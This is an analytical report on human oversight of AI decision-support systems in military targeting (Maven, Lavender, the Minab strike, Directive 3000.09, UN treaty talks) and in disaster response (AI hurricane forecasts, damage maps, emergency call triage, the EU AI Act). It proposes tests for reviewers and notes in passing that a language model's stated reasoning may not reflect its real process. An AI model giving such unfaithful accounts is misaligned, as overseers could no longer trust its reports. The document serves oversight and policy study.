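Someone who knew Iran would also have known that its schools would be open on 28 February, a Saturday. American schools are closed on Saturdays, so a planner who considered children near the base might still have assumed that Saturday morning was a safe time to strike. People absorb this kind of knowledge by living in a place, and may never think to mention it because it seems ordinary to them.

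Even without knowing Minab, experienced targeting officers could have found it suspicious that a small corner of a base had its own wall and its own entrance from the street. They might also have remembered that military families need schools, since the American armed forces run schools on many of their own bases. These clues don't prove that a building is a school, but they are reason enough to ask for a newer picture.

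Checking targets takes time, though less than the pace of the campaign suggests. At half an hour each, the 1,000 targets of the first day would take 500 hours, or 20 hours each for 25 analysts. Even 13,000 targets in 38 days would need only about 22 analysts working eight hours a day. More than 100,000 people in the military use Maven, though qualified analysts are scarcer, and some files need far more than half an hour. But the commanders had time to check the building at Minab, because it was not a fleeting target and the planners had weeks to look at it.

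Gaza is a harder case because a man's membership of an armed group, unlike a building's purpose, usually leaves no traces that anyone can look up. Neighbours who know the truth may be afraid to tell it or have reasons to lie. The vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound was harder still. Someone from the village might have recognised a car full of olive workers on their way home, but the commander had minutes to decide and no villager to ask.

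## What does human oversight of AI-supported military decisions require?

The commander near al-Baghdadi's compound probably had no way of finding out who was in the vehicle. The law of armed conflict requires officers to try to find out such things, but does not punish them for failing to learn what they could not have learned. For an army that uses decision-support systems, the hard question is how thoroughly an officer must check an AI-prepared target file before approving it.

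### The law and the reasonable commander

International humanitarian law puts three main duties on people who plan or order attacks. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilian objects or civilians taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify the target and by choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions states these rules most fully. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the three duties as binding custom.

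The law doesn't set how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a tank or killing a general, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had burned much of northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came in force. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was real. But honesty alone is not enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available".

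AI-prepared documents make it harder to say which information was available to a commander. Suppose a headquarters holds a note that a building is a school, as the US military reportedly did before the Minab strike, but the AI-prepared file leaves the note out. The commander could argue that it was reasonable to rely on a system with a good record. A prosecutor could reply that the duty to verify includes looking for facts that can be found in a few clicks. International courts have not settled this question. The prosecutor has the better argument, because otherwise an army could protect its commanders from blame by giving them shorter summaries. But no commander can read everything, so the planners who decided what the summaries would contain must bear some of the responsibility.

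How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a crew under missile attack can do less than a planning staff. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse skipped checks. On this view, an army that chooses to attack 1,000 targets on the first day must also find the people to verify them.

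These duties fall on people, whom the protocol describes as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's law of war manual likewise holds that the rules bind persons and not weapons. One reason is that a court can punish an officer, and the prospect of punishment may make other officers more careful, but neither is true of a program. The duties also require judgement, because nobody can measure whether harm is excessive the way they can measure a blast radius. Human Rights Watch points out that giving this job to a person makes sense only if the person has the training, information, time and procedures to do it.

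*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates three stages at which people may use a system like Lavender to help them: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Legal qualification means deciding which kinds of people the army may lawfully attack, for example whether an armed group's accountant counts as a fighter. Classification means deciding whether a particular man belongs to that category, and identification and location means establishing whether he is the man in this house tonight. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is male is checking a small part of the last stage. If the people who set up the system defined "member" too broadly, the same faulty definition was applied to every name on the list, and checking a single name more carefully will not reveal the error.

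### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, with exceptions for some human-supervised defensive systems.

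The directive binds the department, but it is a policy the department can rewrite. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to the armed services committees in June, objects that federal law does not clearly forbid weapons from choosing and killing people without real human control. That month, senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

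Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that only analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They think officials have wrongly assumed that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still gives the order. In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the software for ways to strike it. When the target gets ready to move, the analyst asks again for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software proposes a bigger bomb and gives a new estimate of the civilian harm. The commander and the lawyer may then weigh the risk of escape against the risk to civilians well, but they are considering only the bomb and the estimate the software gave them, for a target from a list they did not write.

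The gap is narrower for software built into a weapon, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them by priority. Maven, however, is a separate platform that serves many weapons. A missile meets the definition as long as an officer selects the target, whether the officer studied the file for two hours or two seconds. Under this policy, a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which is obviously dangerous, therefore gets more scrutiny than a target list that shapes thousands of strikes. Taylor, the legal scholar whose work the Asser Institute's *New publication* describes, similarly thinks that software in general probably faces less scrutiny and fewer obstacles than autonomous weapons do.

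Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The extended directive would require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, readable logs of the system's reasoning, and the legal review that new weapons get. It could sensibly be limited to software that proposes or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, because almost any software in a headquarters supports decisions, and a senior review of each spreadsheet would achieve nothing. A language model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, so a log of which documents the system retrieved, and how old they were, would be more reliable evidence than a log of its reasoning.

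In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warned in July that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update.

### What governments have agreed

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States and endorsed by more than fifty states, has a wider scope than the directive because it covers all military AI. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. But it is not binding, and nobody inspects whether states follow it. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch still listed it among the main commitments on military AI, but criticised all of them for abstract talk of "responsibility" that could obscure states' existing duties. The EU's AI Act does not provide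 binding rules here either, because it excludes military uses.

Talks on binding rules have focused on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

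Russia, the other major power that resisted, contends that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last hours of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere, whereas the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward.

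Russia is right that existing law applies, and that law already makes bombing a school illegal. But it does not specify how long a person must look at a file or what they must be able to see, so states could accept the same three duties and still disagree completely on both points. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", a phrase from the title of her statement (ICRC, 2026).

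Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Maven and Lavender, because a person approves the strikes. AI decision support came up separately, in informal UN exchanges in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used those exchanges to call for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place.

### Five conditions an inspector could test

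The phrase "human in the loop", which armies often use to answer these worries, could describe a careful lawyer or an exhausted officer clicking through a list. The four things that Human Rights Watch says judgement needs are a better start. The definition of human oversight as the ability of a responsible person to understand, question, change or stop a decision in time adds two more requirements. The person must be free to refuse, and others must be able to find out afterwards what happened. The table combines these requirements into five conditions, each with a suggested test for an inspector.

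| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the minutes spent on real files with the minutes reviewers needed in exercises to find planted errors | Officers approve files faster than anyone could open the attachments |
| Access to the evidence | Pick approved files at random and ask the approver to bring up the image or report behind each claim, with its date | The approver can see only the software's summary |
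| Competence | Plant known errors among real files and count how many each reviewer finds | Reviewers miss most of them, or start missing more after a change of model |
| Authority to refuse | Count refusals and follow what happened to the file and to the officer | Nobody refuses, or refused files come back unchanged to a more willing officer |
| A reviewable record | Ask an outsider to reconstruct the decision from the log | The log holds only a name and a time |

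The conditions depend on each other. An officer who has an hour but only a summary can't use the time to check the summary against the evidence. If the officer has the evidence but no training, they may see a new wall in a satellite picture without realising that it could matter.

Testing reviewers' competence takes many planted errors, because a small sample gives an imprecise catch rate. A reviewer who finds 40 out of 50 has a catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Two such reviewers working separately would together miss only 4% of errors if their mistakes were unrelated. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, however, they will miss the same errors, and the second review will add almost nothing. The planted errors should therefore include omissions and outdated facts as well as false statements, and somebody must ensure that no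 file containing them can lead to a strike.

### How many reviewers does a thousand targets need?

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) put the number of targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran at roughly 1,000. A single approver working around the clock would have had to decide on one about every 86 seconds. If each file took 30 minutes to review, about 21 reviewers would have had to work without pause. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim that the Maven programme has since reached 5,000 targets in one day, or about one every 17 seconds.

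| Targets a day | Review of each target | Reviewers at work at any moment | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes, one reviewer | 21 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes each, two independent reviewers | 42 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 30 minutes, one reviewer | 105 | 313 |

These figures are only an illustration, since staffs prepare many targets months or years in advance. They also assume that files arrive evenly. A staff of 21 reviewers would be busy more than 99% of the time, so a burst of new targets would create a backlog and pressure to clear it.

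Preparing targets early makes human oversight much easier, provided that someone checks each target again before the strike. If reviewers spend five minutes looking at a recent picture of each of 1,000 prepared targets, four of them working at the same time can finish in about 21 hours, which is very little time for an air campaign that has taken months to plan.

A headquarters could also spend more time on some files than on others, since a radar in the desert needs less study than a building in a town. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 800 files and 80 minutes on each of the other 200, the total falls from 500 hours to 400, which 17 people can cover, and the riskier files get far more attention than before. But somebody has to sort the files first. If the software sorts them using the same records, a school that the database lists as part of a naval base goes into the ten-minute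 pile. Sorting by distance from the nearest houses, measured on a new image, would be safer than relying on the label in the file.

### The cost of overruling a machine

An officer may have the formal authority to refuse a target but good personal reasons not to use it. An officer who cancels a strike can be identified from the log if the target turns out to have been planning an ambush, whereas blame for approving a bad target is spread across the analysts, the lawyer, the database and the software. Rightly cancelling a strike usually leaves no evidence that the decision was right, so officers don't get promoted for it.

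Stanislav Petrov, the best-known officer to overrule a military warning system, gained little from it. He was on duty in September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. He reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. By his own account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook.

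This is one man's story, and research on what overruling AI does to military careers is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in imaginary malpractice cases, all of which had ended badly. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed its advice more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard treatment got no similar protection. An officer who expects others to reason like this will see that agreeing with the AI is usually safer, although a promotion board isn't a jury and officers may respect a colleague who stands by their own judgement.

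Armies can change these incentives. A system could require a written reason for approving a target as well as for refusing one, so that approval is no longer the easier option. Refused files could go automatically to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. Planted errors also let an army identify and reward officers who refuse the right files. Rewarding every refusal would be a mistake, because officers would then refuse good targets to improve their figures.

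### When the software finds too many lawful targets

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky think there would still be a problem even if an army met all five conditions and every target on its list were lawful. Shereshevsky explains that humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and permits attacks on enemy forces, but never requires an army to attack every lawful target. In the past, armies held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find more targets. Software like the Gospel, which reportedly found more targets in a day than analysts had found in a year, removes that last limit.

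Lawyers apply the rule of proportionality to one attack at a time. Suppose a staff expects each strike to kill two civilians and reasonably judges that this is not excessive. Five thousand such strikes would kill about 10,000 civilians. Each strike could be lawful, because the rule sets no limit on the total.

George Orwell recalled holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War when he had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, so a program that recommended only lawful targets would have been correct to list him. Because of cases like this, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do.

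*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may anger a government whose help the army will need for a peace settlement, or lose the cooperation of villagers who had been passing on information. Much of what the policy adviser needs to know is tacit, such as how a particular ally will react, and may not be in the target file. But an adviser who has to make this judgement a thousand times a day will soon stop giving it serious thought.

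Shereshevsky discusses a stricter version of proportionality for strikes that software has helped to prepare. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or could allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that states would struggle to define "high-value", and that an enemy might respond by hiding among civilians. The rule would also need reliable records of which strikes involved AI, and the US military has told journalists that it has no way of knowing whether a particular strike did. A weekly or monthly limit on expected civilian deaths, however the army found its targets, would avoid that problem, but a commander who had reached the limit might have to leave a dangerous target alone.

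Nobody knows how much a shortage of targets restrained armies. Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny in the winter of 1999–2000 without decision-support systems. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army that deeply hates its enemy would cause less destruction without these systems, and says the question needs empirical study.

### Can speed protect civilians?

Supporters of these systems reply that faster and wider analysis can help people comply with the law and lower the risk to civilians, an argument recorded in an ICRC report. A program might show that a smaller bomb would be enough, or that a street empties after eight in the evening. A quick answer also helps when soldiers are under fire and the alternative is to shell the whole village.

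Whether speed has this effect depends on how the staff uses the time it saves. Suppose a team has 300 working hours a day, and software cuts the time needed to prepare a target file from three hours to 30 minutes. The team used to prepare 100 files a day. It could still prepare 100 and spend two and a half more hours checking each one, or it could prepare 600 and check each no more than before. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that the army tried out in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as a way to double its lethality by cutting targeting from hours or days to minutes. An army that describes the benefit this way probably intends to use most of the saved time for more strikes.

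Summers accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants governments to decide now which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. One way to use it for oversight would be to treat software that removes targets differently from software that adds them. If a checking program wrongly removes a barracks from the list, the army loses an opportunity but can look again later, whereas people die if a targeting program wrongly adds a clinic. A moratorium of the kind Human Rights Watch proposes could stop AI from nominating targets while still allowing it to flag targets for removal. Reviewers would still have to check the remaining targets themselves.

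### The audit and the hearing

The Pentagon calls its official approach to such problems Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined how the department carries it out. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its chief digital and AI office leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of its responsible use, and Responsible AI is itself meant to speed up adoption by building trust. These aims can be compatible, since officers will avoid a tool that keeps failing. But the office now also runs Maven, so it would be responsible for saying if its own program needed to slow down.

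Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the audit, reports that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The council still has no charter. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage that had left seven of ten posts empty. The Pentagon agreed with both.

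The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Ten selected cases cannot show how common these answers would be across all 378 cases. The recommendations concern meetings and staffing, and carrying them out would not show whether any officer had enough time or evidence to review a target.

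The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to adopt AI faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of their release and lets a board waive testing rules that are not written into law. A presidential memorandum in June made it a priority to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, but assigned no office or funding to the task. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it adopts.

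Thirty days could be enough for a useful test if the department had enough testers. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one file in 1,000, testers need to check about 3,000 representative files and find no serious errors. At half an hour per file, that is 1,500 hours, or a month's work for ten people. The three people in the Responsible AI posts would need more than three months, by which time the department might have adopted the next model, though they would not have to do all the work because other Pentagon offices also test AI. Before testing starts, someone also has to assemble 3,000 files with known answers and keep them from the companies whose models will be tested.

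On 16 September 2026, a month before the audit came out, the House of Representatives' human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who could have described how officers review targets in practice did not have to answer questions. The commission cannot write laws, but the armed services committees can, and they could start by asking the Pentagon how long officers spent on each approval in the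 first week of the war and how many targets they refused.

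## How does the problem differ in disaster response?

People who command the response to floods, fires and storms also have to decide quickly from documents that others prepared, but they have much better evidence of how accurate those documents are. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, publishes its forecast errors every year, while armies publish nothing comparable about their targets.

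### Who is in charge of a disaster?

Most American emergency services use the Incident Command System, which Californian fire agencies developed after disastrous wildfires in 1970. The first qualified officer on the scene takes command and hands over if someone more suitable arrives. The incident commander sets the objectives, approves a written plan for the next shift and is responsible for the crews' safety. An operations section directs the crews, a planning section gathers information and drafts the plan, and two other sections handle supplies and money.

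In a large disaster, the police, the fire service and the county each have their own legal powers, so their leaders may command jointly and agree on one plan. The house fires that Klein studied needed only the simplest version of this system. A hurricane response can involve thousands of people for weeks, and its planning looks more like a brigade staff's.

In disaster response, military units help the civil authorities, who stay in charge. An American governor can call out the state's National Guard and, if that isn't enough, ask the president for federal help. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, can then give the Pentagon specific tasks. Federal troops stay under their own officers, but the law generally bars them from policing. A nearby military commander can also help for up to 72 hours without waiting for higher approval, if civil authorities ask and lives are at stake. An officer sent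 to help may know almost nothing about the local terrain, even with deep knowledge of helicopters.

### What changes without an enemy?

AI now helps prepare forecasts of storms, floods and fires, maps of damaged buildings, and urgency ratings for emergency calls. It also helps draft situation reports, which list closed roads, missing people and full shelters for the commander.

| | War | Disaster |
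|---|---|---|
| Deception | The enemy hides, feints and learns what the software looks for | A storm does not react to the forecast, though people may still spread false reports |
| Feedback | Often late, secret or missing | Everyone can see within days where a storm went |
| Data | Mostly secret | Mostly public, so outsiders can check the results |
| Errors | A wrongful strike kills people, and holding fire is often the safer choice | A missed warning and a needless evacuation can both kill people |

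Storms therefore come close to providing the regular cues and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for trusting an expert's intuition. Both also help software, but they are much weaker for rare events such as a dam collapse, which a commander may face once and a program may have few examples of.

Some deception remains in disaster response. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, the rail operator Network Rail stopped trains at a bridge in Lancaster because a picture online showed it badly damaged. The picture was apparently AI-generated, and inspectors found the bridge intact.

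Missing reports are probably a bigger problem than false ones. The places that a disaster hits hardest often lose power and phone service, so they may send the fewest messages. Hurricane Helene knocked out both across much of western North Carolina in 2024. A program that drafts a situation report from incoming messages could list a dozen flooded streets in a town with working phones and leave out a valley that has lost all its bridges. An experienced commander would worry about the valley because nobody there had called. Software could flag it too, but only if someone had thought to make it list the districts that had stopped sending messages.

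### Google DeepMind's storm forecasts

The National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. Conventional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and run much faster.

The Center worked with Google DeepMind on an AI hurricane model that the Center's forecasters began using in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff tested the AI models before relying on them, then used them alongside their other tools. He values them partly because they make different kinds of errors from conventional models.

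*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models' forecasts for the same storms. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre in 2025.

| Days ahead | Atlantic: forecasters | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: forecasters | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
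|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had an average error 18% smaller than the forecasters'. The forecasters could use the model's output when they wrote their own forecasts, so the gap suggests that they gave it too little weight. It doesn't show how they would have done without the model. They could hardly have known at the time that they were underweighting it, and trusting a new model heavily after a few good weeks would have been rash. Even the full season is a small sample, because the 103 three-day forecasts came from about a dozen storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to share errors.

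Under the rule for weighting two estimates, the forecasters' judgement still improves the combined forecast as long as the correlation between their errors and the model's is below roughly 0.8. The correlation rises towards that limit as forecasters follow the model more closely.

People's wind speed forecasts had smaller errors than DeepMind's at every range in the eastern Pacific, and about the same errors in the Atlantic. The official forecasts also caught more cases of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, than the models did. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was introduced only in 2025.

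Hogsett says the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The 2025 track errors contradict his claim about skill. His claim about consistency is better supported, since the official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 changed less from one to the next than those of several leading conventional models. Emergency managers need consistency because they can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

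Hogsett's example of AI's value is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, show that four days before landfall the official track forecast was 11 nautical miles off. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other individual model.

By September 2026, DeepMind's model was again predicting storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts in both oceans, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start,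 and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its model can give an extra day of warning. The 2025 Atlantic figures support this only against the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. DeepMind's three-day forecast error was 66.5 miles, close to that model's two-day error of 65.2 miles. The gain over the human forecasters at three days was only about nine hours.

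Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that other AI models have not all done as well. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its conventional model did in 2025. But it showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An official who had learned to trust its track forecasts could have made a serious mistake by also trusting its intensity forecasts.

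### Damage maps and the view from the ground

After a disaster, commanders need to know which neighbourhoods to search first, and inspectors can't visit every building in time. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that maps damage from satellite pictures. An analyst marks some damaged and intact buildings on a picture of the area. The software uses these to train a small model for that scene, applies it to the rest of the picture, and calculates how much of each building looks damaged. Each round takes one or two hours. In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and the software scores the others in seconds.

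Models trained on past disasters often lose accuracy on new ones, and training a new model for each disaster avoids this problem. It also divides the work sensibly, since a person decides what damage looks like in that disaster and the software applies that judgement thousands of times.

Microsoft's researchers used this approach to map damaged buildings after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023. Compared with ground surveys, the map was right about 86% of the buildings it marked as damaged (precision) and found 80% of the buildings that were damaged (recall). In a town with 1,000 damaged buildings, a map with this accuracy would miss 200 and wrongly mark about 130 others. It is accurate enough for choosing which district to search first, but a crew shouldn't skip a house because the map shows it as intact.

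The same laboratory's earlier model, which mapped damage after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, performed worse and made more serious errors. An independent study later checked it on health facilities. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely raised false alarms (high specificity) but missed much of the damage (low sensitivity). A commander who relied on such a map might send patients to a hospital that could no longer treat them.

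HASTE's reports give the estimated number of damaged buildings with a 95% confidence interval, which is better than a bare total. But the analyst checks the sample using the same imagery, so the interval doesn't account for damage that can't be seen from above, such as cracked walls under an intact roof. The faster version also scores only buildings whose outlines are already in a database, so it could miss a new or informal settlement.

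At recent disasters, drones produced 47 to 369 gigabytes of high-resolution pictures a day, more than experts could examine on the spot. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how AI assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, using drone pictures from Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The researchers inspected every result before passing it on.

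Manzini and colleagues' best model scored 0.554 in tests on disasters that weren't in its training data. The score averages accuracy across five levels of damage, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.175. When the building outlines didn't line up with the pictures, performance fell by at least 39%, and people had to correct the alignment by hand. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured how the system affected the response.

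The researchers trained 91 disaster workers to use the system and were surprised by how little the workers cared about its accuracy. Only one question was about how well the model performed, and the workers were mostly interested in whether the maps would fit existing procedures. That attitude is reasonable while researchers check each map, but it will be dangerous if agencies later drop the check to save time.

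### Emergency calls and the EU's oversight rule

Accurate software can fail to improve decisions in emergency call triage. In Copenhagen, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers had recognised 73%. The researchers then ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, on live calls that the program had flagged. Dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised 93% of the real cardiac arrests in these calls, and those who didn't recognised 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

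Only about one flagged call in eight was a cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had some reason to discount the alerts. The trial could not show how they would handle the cardiac arrests that the program missed.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients, according to the wording quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Emergency services may still use such systems, but with extra duties.

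The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, which the article names.

The article covers two of the five conditions for oversight of military AI, competence and the authority to refuse. It doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or require anyone to measure how often people accept wrong advice. It also leaves out algorithm aversion. If the Copenhagen dispatchers dismissed some correct alerts, reminding them about automation bias could have led them to dismiss more.

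These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A public control room that installed a triage program in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before the oversight rule applied.

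The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and its *Essential Services* gives examples of what is and isn't high-risk. A program that alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening emergency is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do, but one that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not. General disaster forecasting is not high-risk either, so storm models like DeepMind's probably aren't, but a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews is.

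An exemption covers software that analyses weather risks before a probable emergency to help officials position firefighters or flood barriers, provided that human analysts and "the competent commander" confirm its assessment. The exemption relies on these people to check the assessment properly, but it also frees the software's provider from the Article 14 duties that would help them do so.

A military AI system can come under the EU AI Act if an army uses it for disaster relief. The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, even temporary civilian or humanitarian use brings such a system within scope. A European army that used its targeting platform to decide where to send rescue boats would therefore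 have to consider rules that don't apply when the platform ranks targets.

### Who orders people to leave?

In most American states, a governor, county official or mayor orders evacuations, usually on the advice of emergency managers. The National Hurricane Center issues warnings but doesn't order evacuations, and soldiers who come to help don't have the power to order them.

These officials can make deadly mistakes by ordering an evacuation that proves unnecessary or by ordering one too late. In September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than two million people fled the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita. The storm weakened and turned away from the city. Roughly 100 people died in the evacuation, including more than 20 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. In 2022, Lee County in Florida waited until the day before Hurricane Ian struck to order people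 out. The New York Times reported that the county's plan called for an evacuation at a 10% chance of a six-foot storm surge, and that forecasts had reached that level two days earlier. Dozens of people died there.

A threshold like Lee County's can be sensible even though most evacuations ordered near it will prove unnecessary. Suppose that evacuating a town causes two deaths from traffic accidents and interrupted medical care, while staying causes 40 deaths if the storm hits and none if it misses. Evacuation then saves lives on average whenever the chance of a hit is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. At a 6% chance, about 94% of evacuations will prove needless, even though each was the right decision. But people who have sat in traffic for a storm that missed may not leave for the next one.

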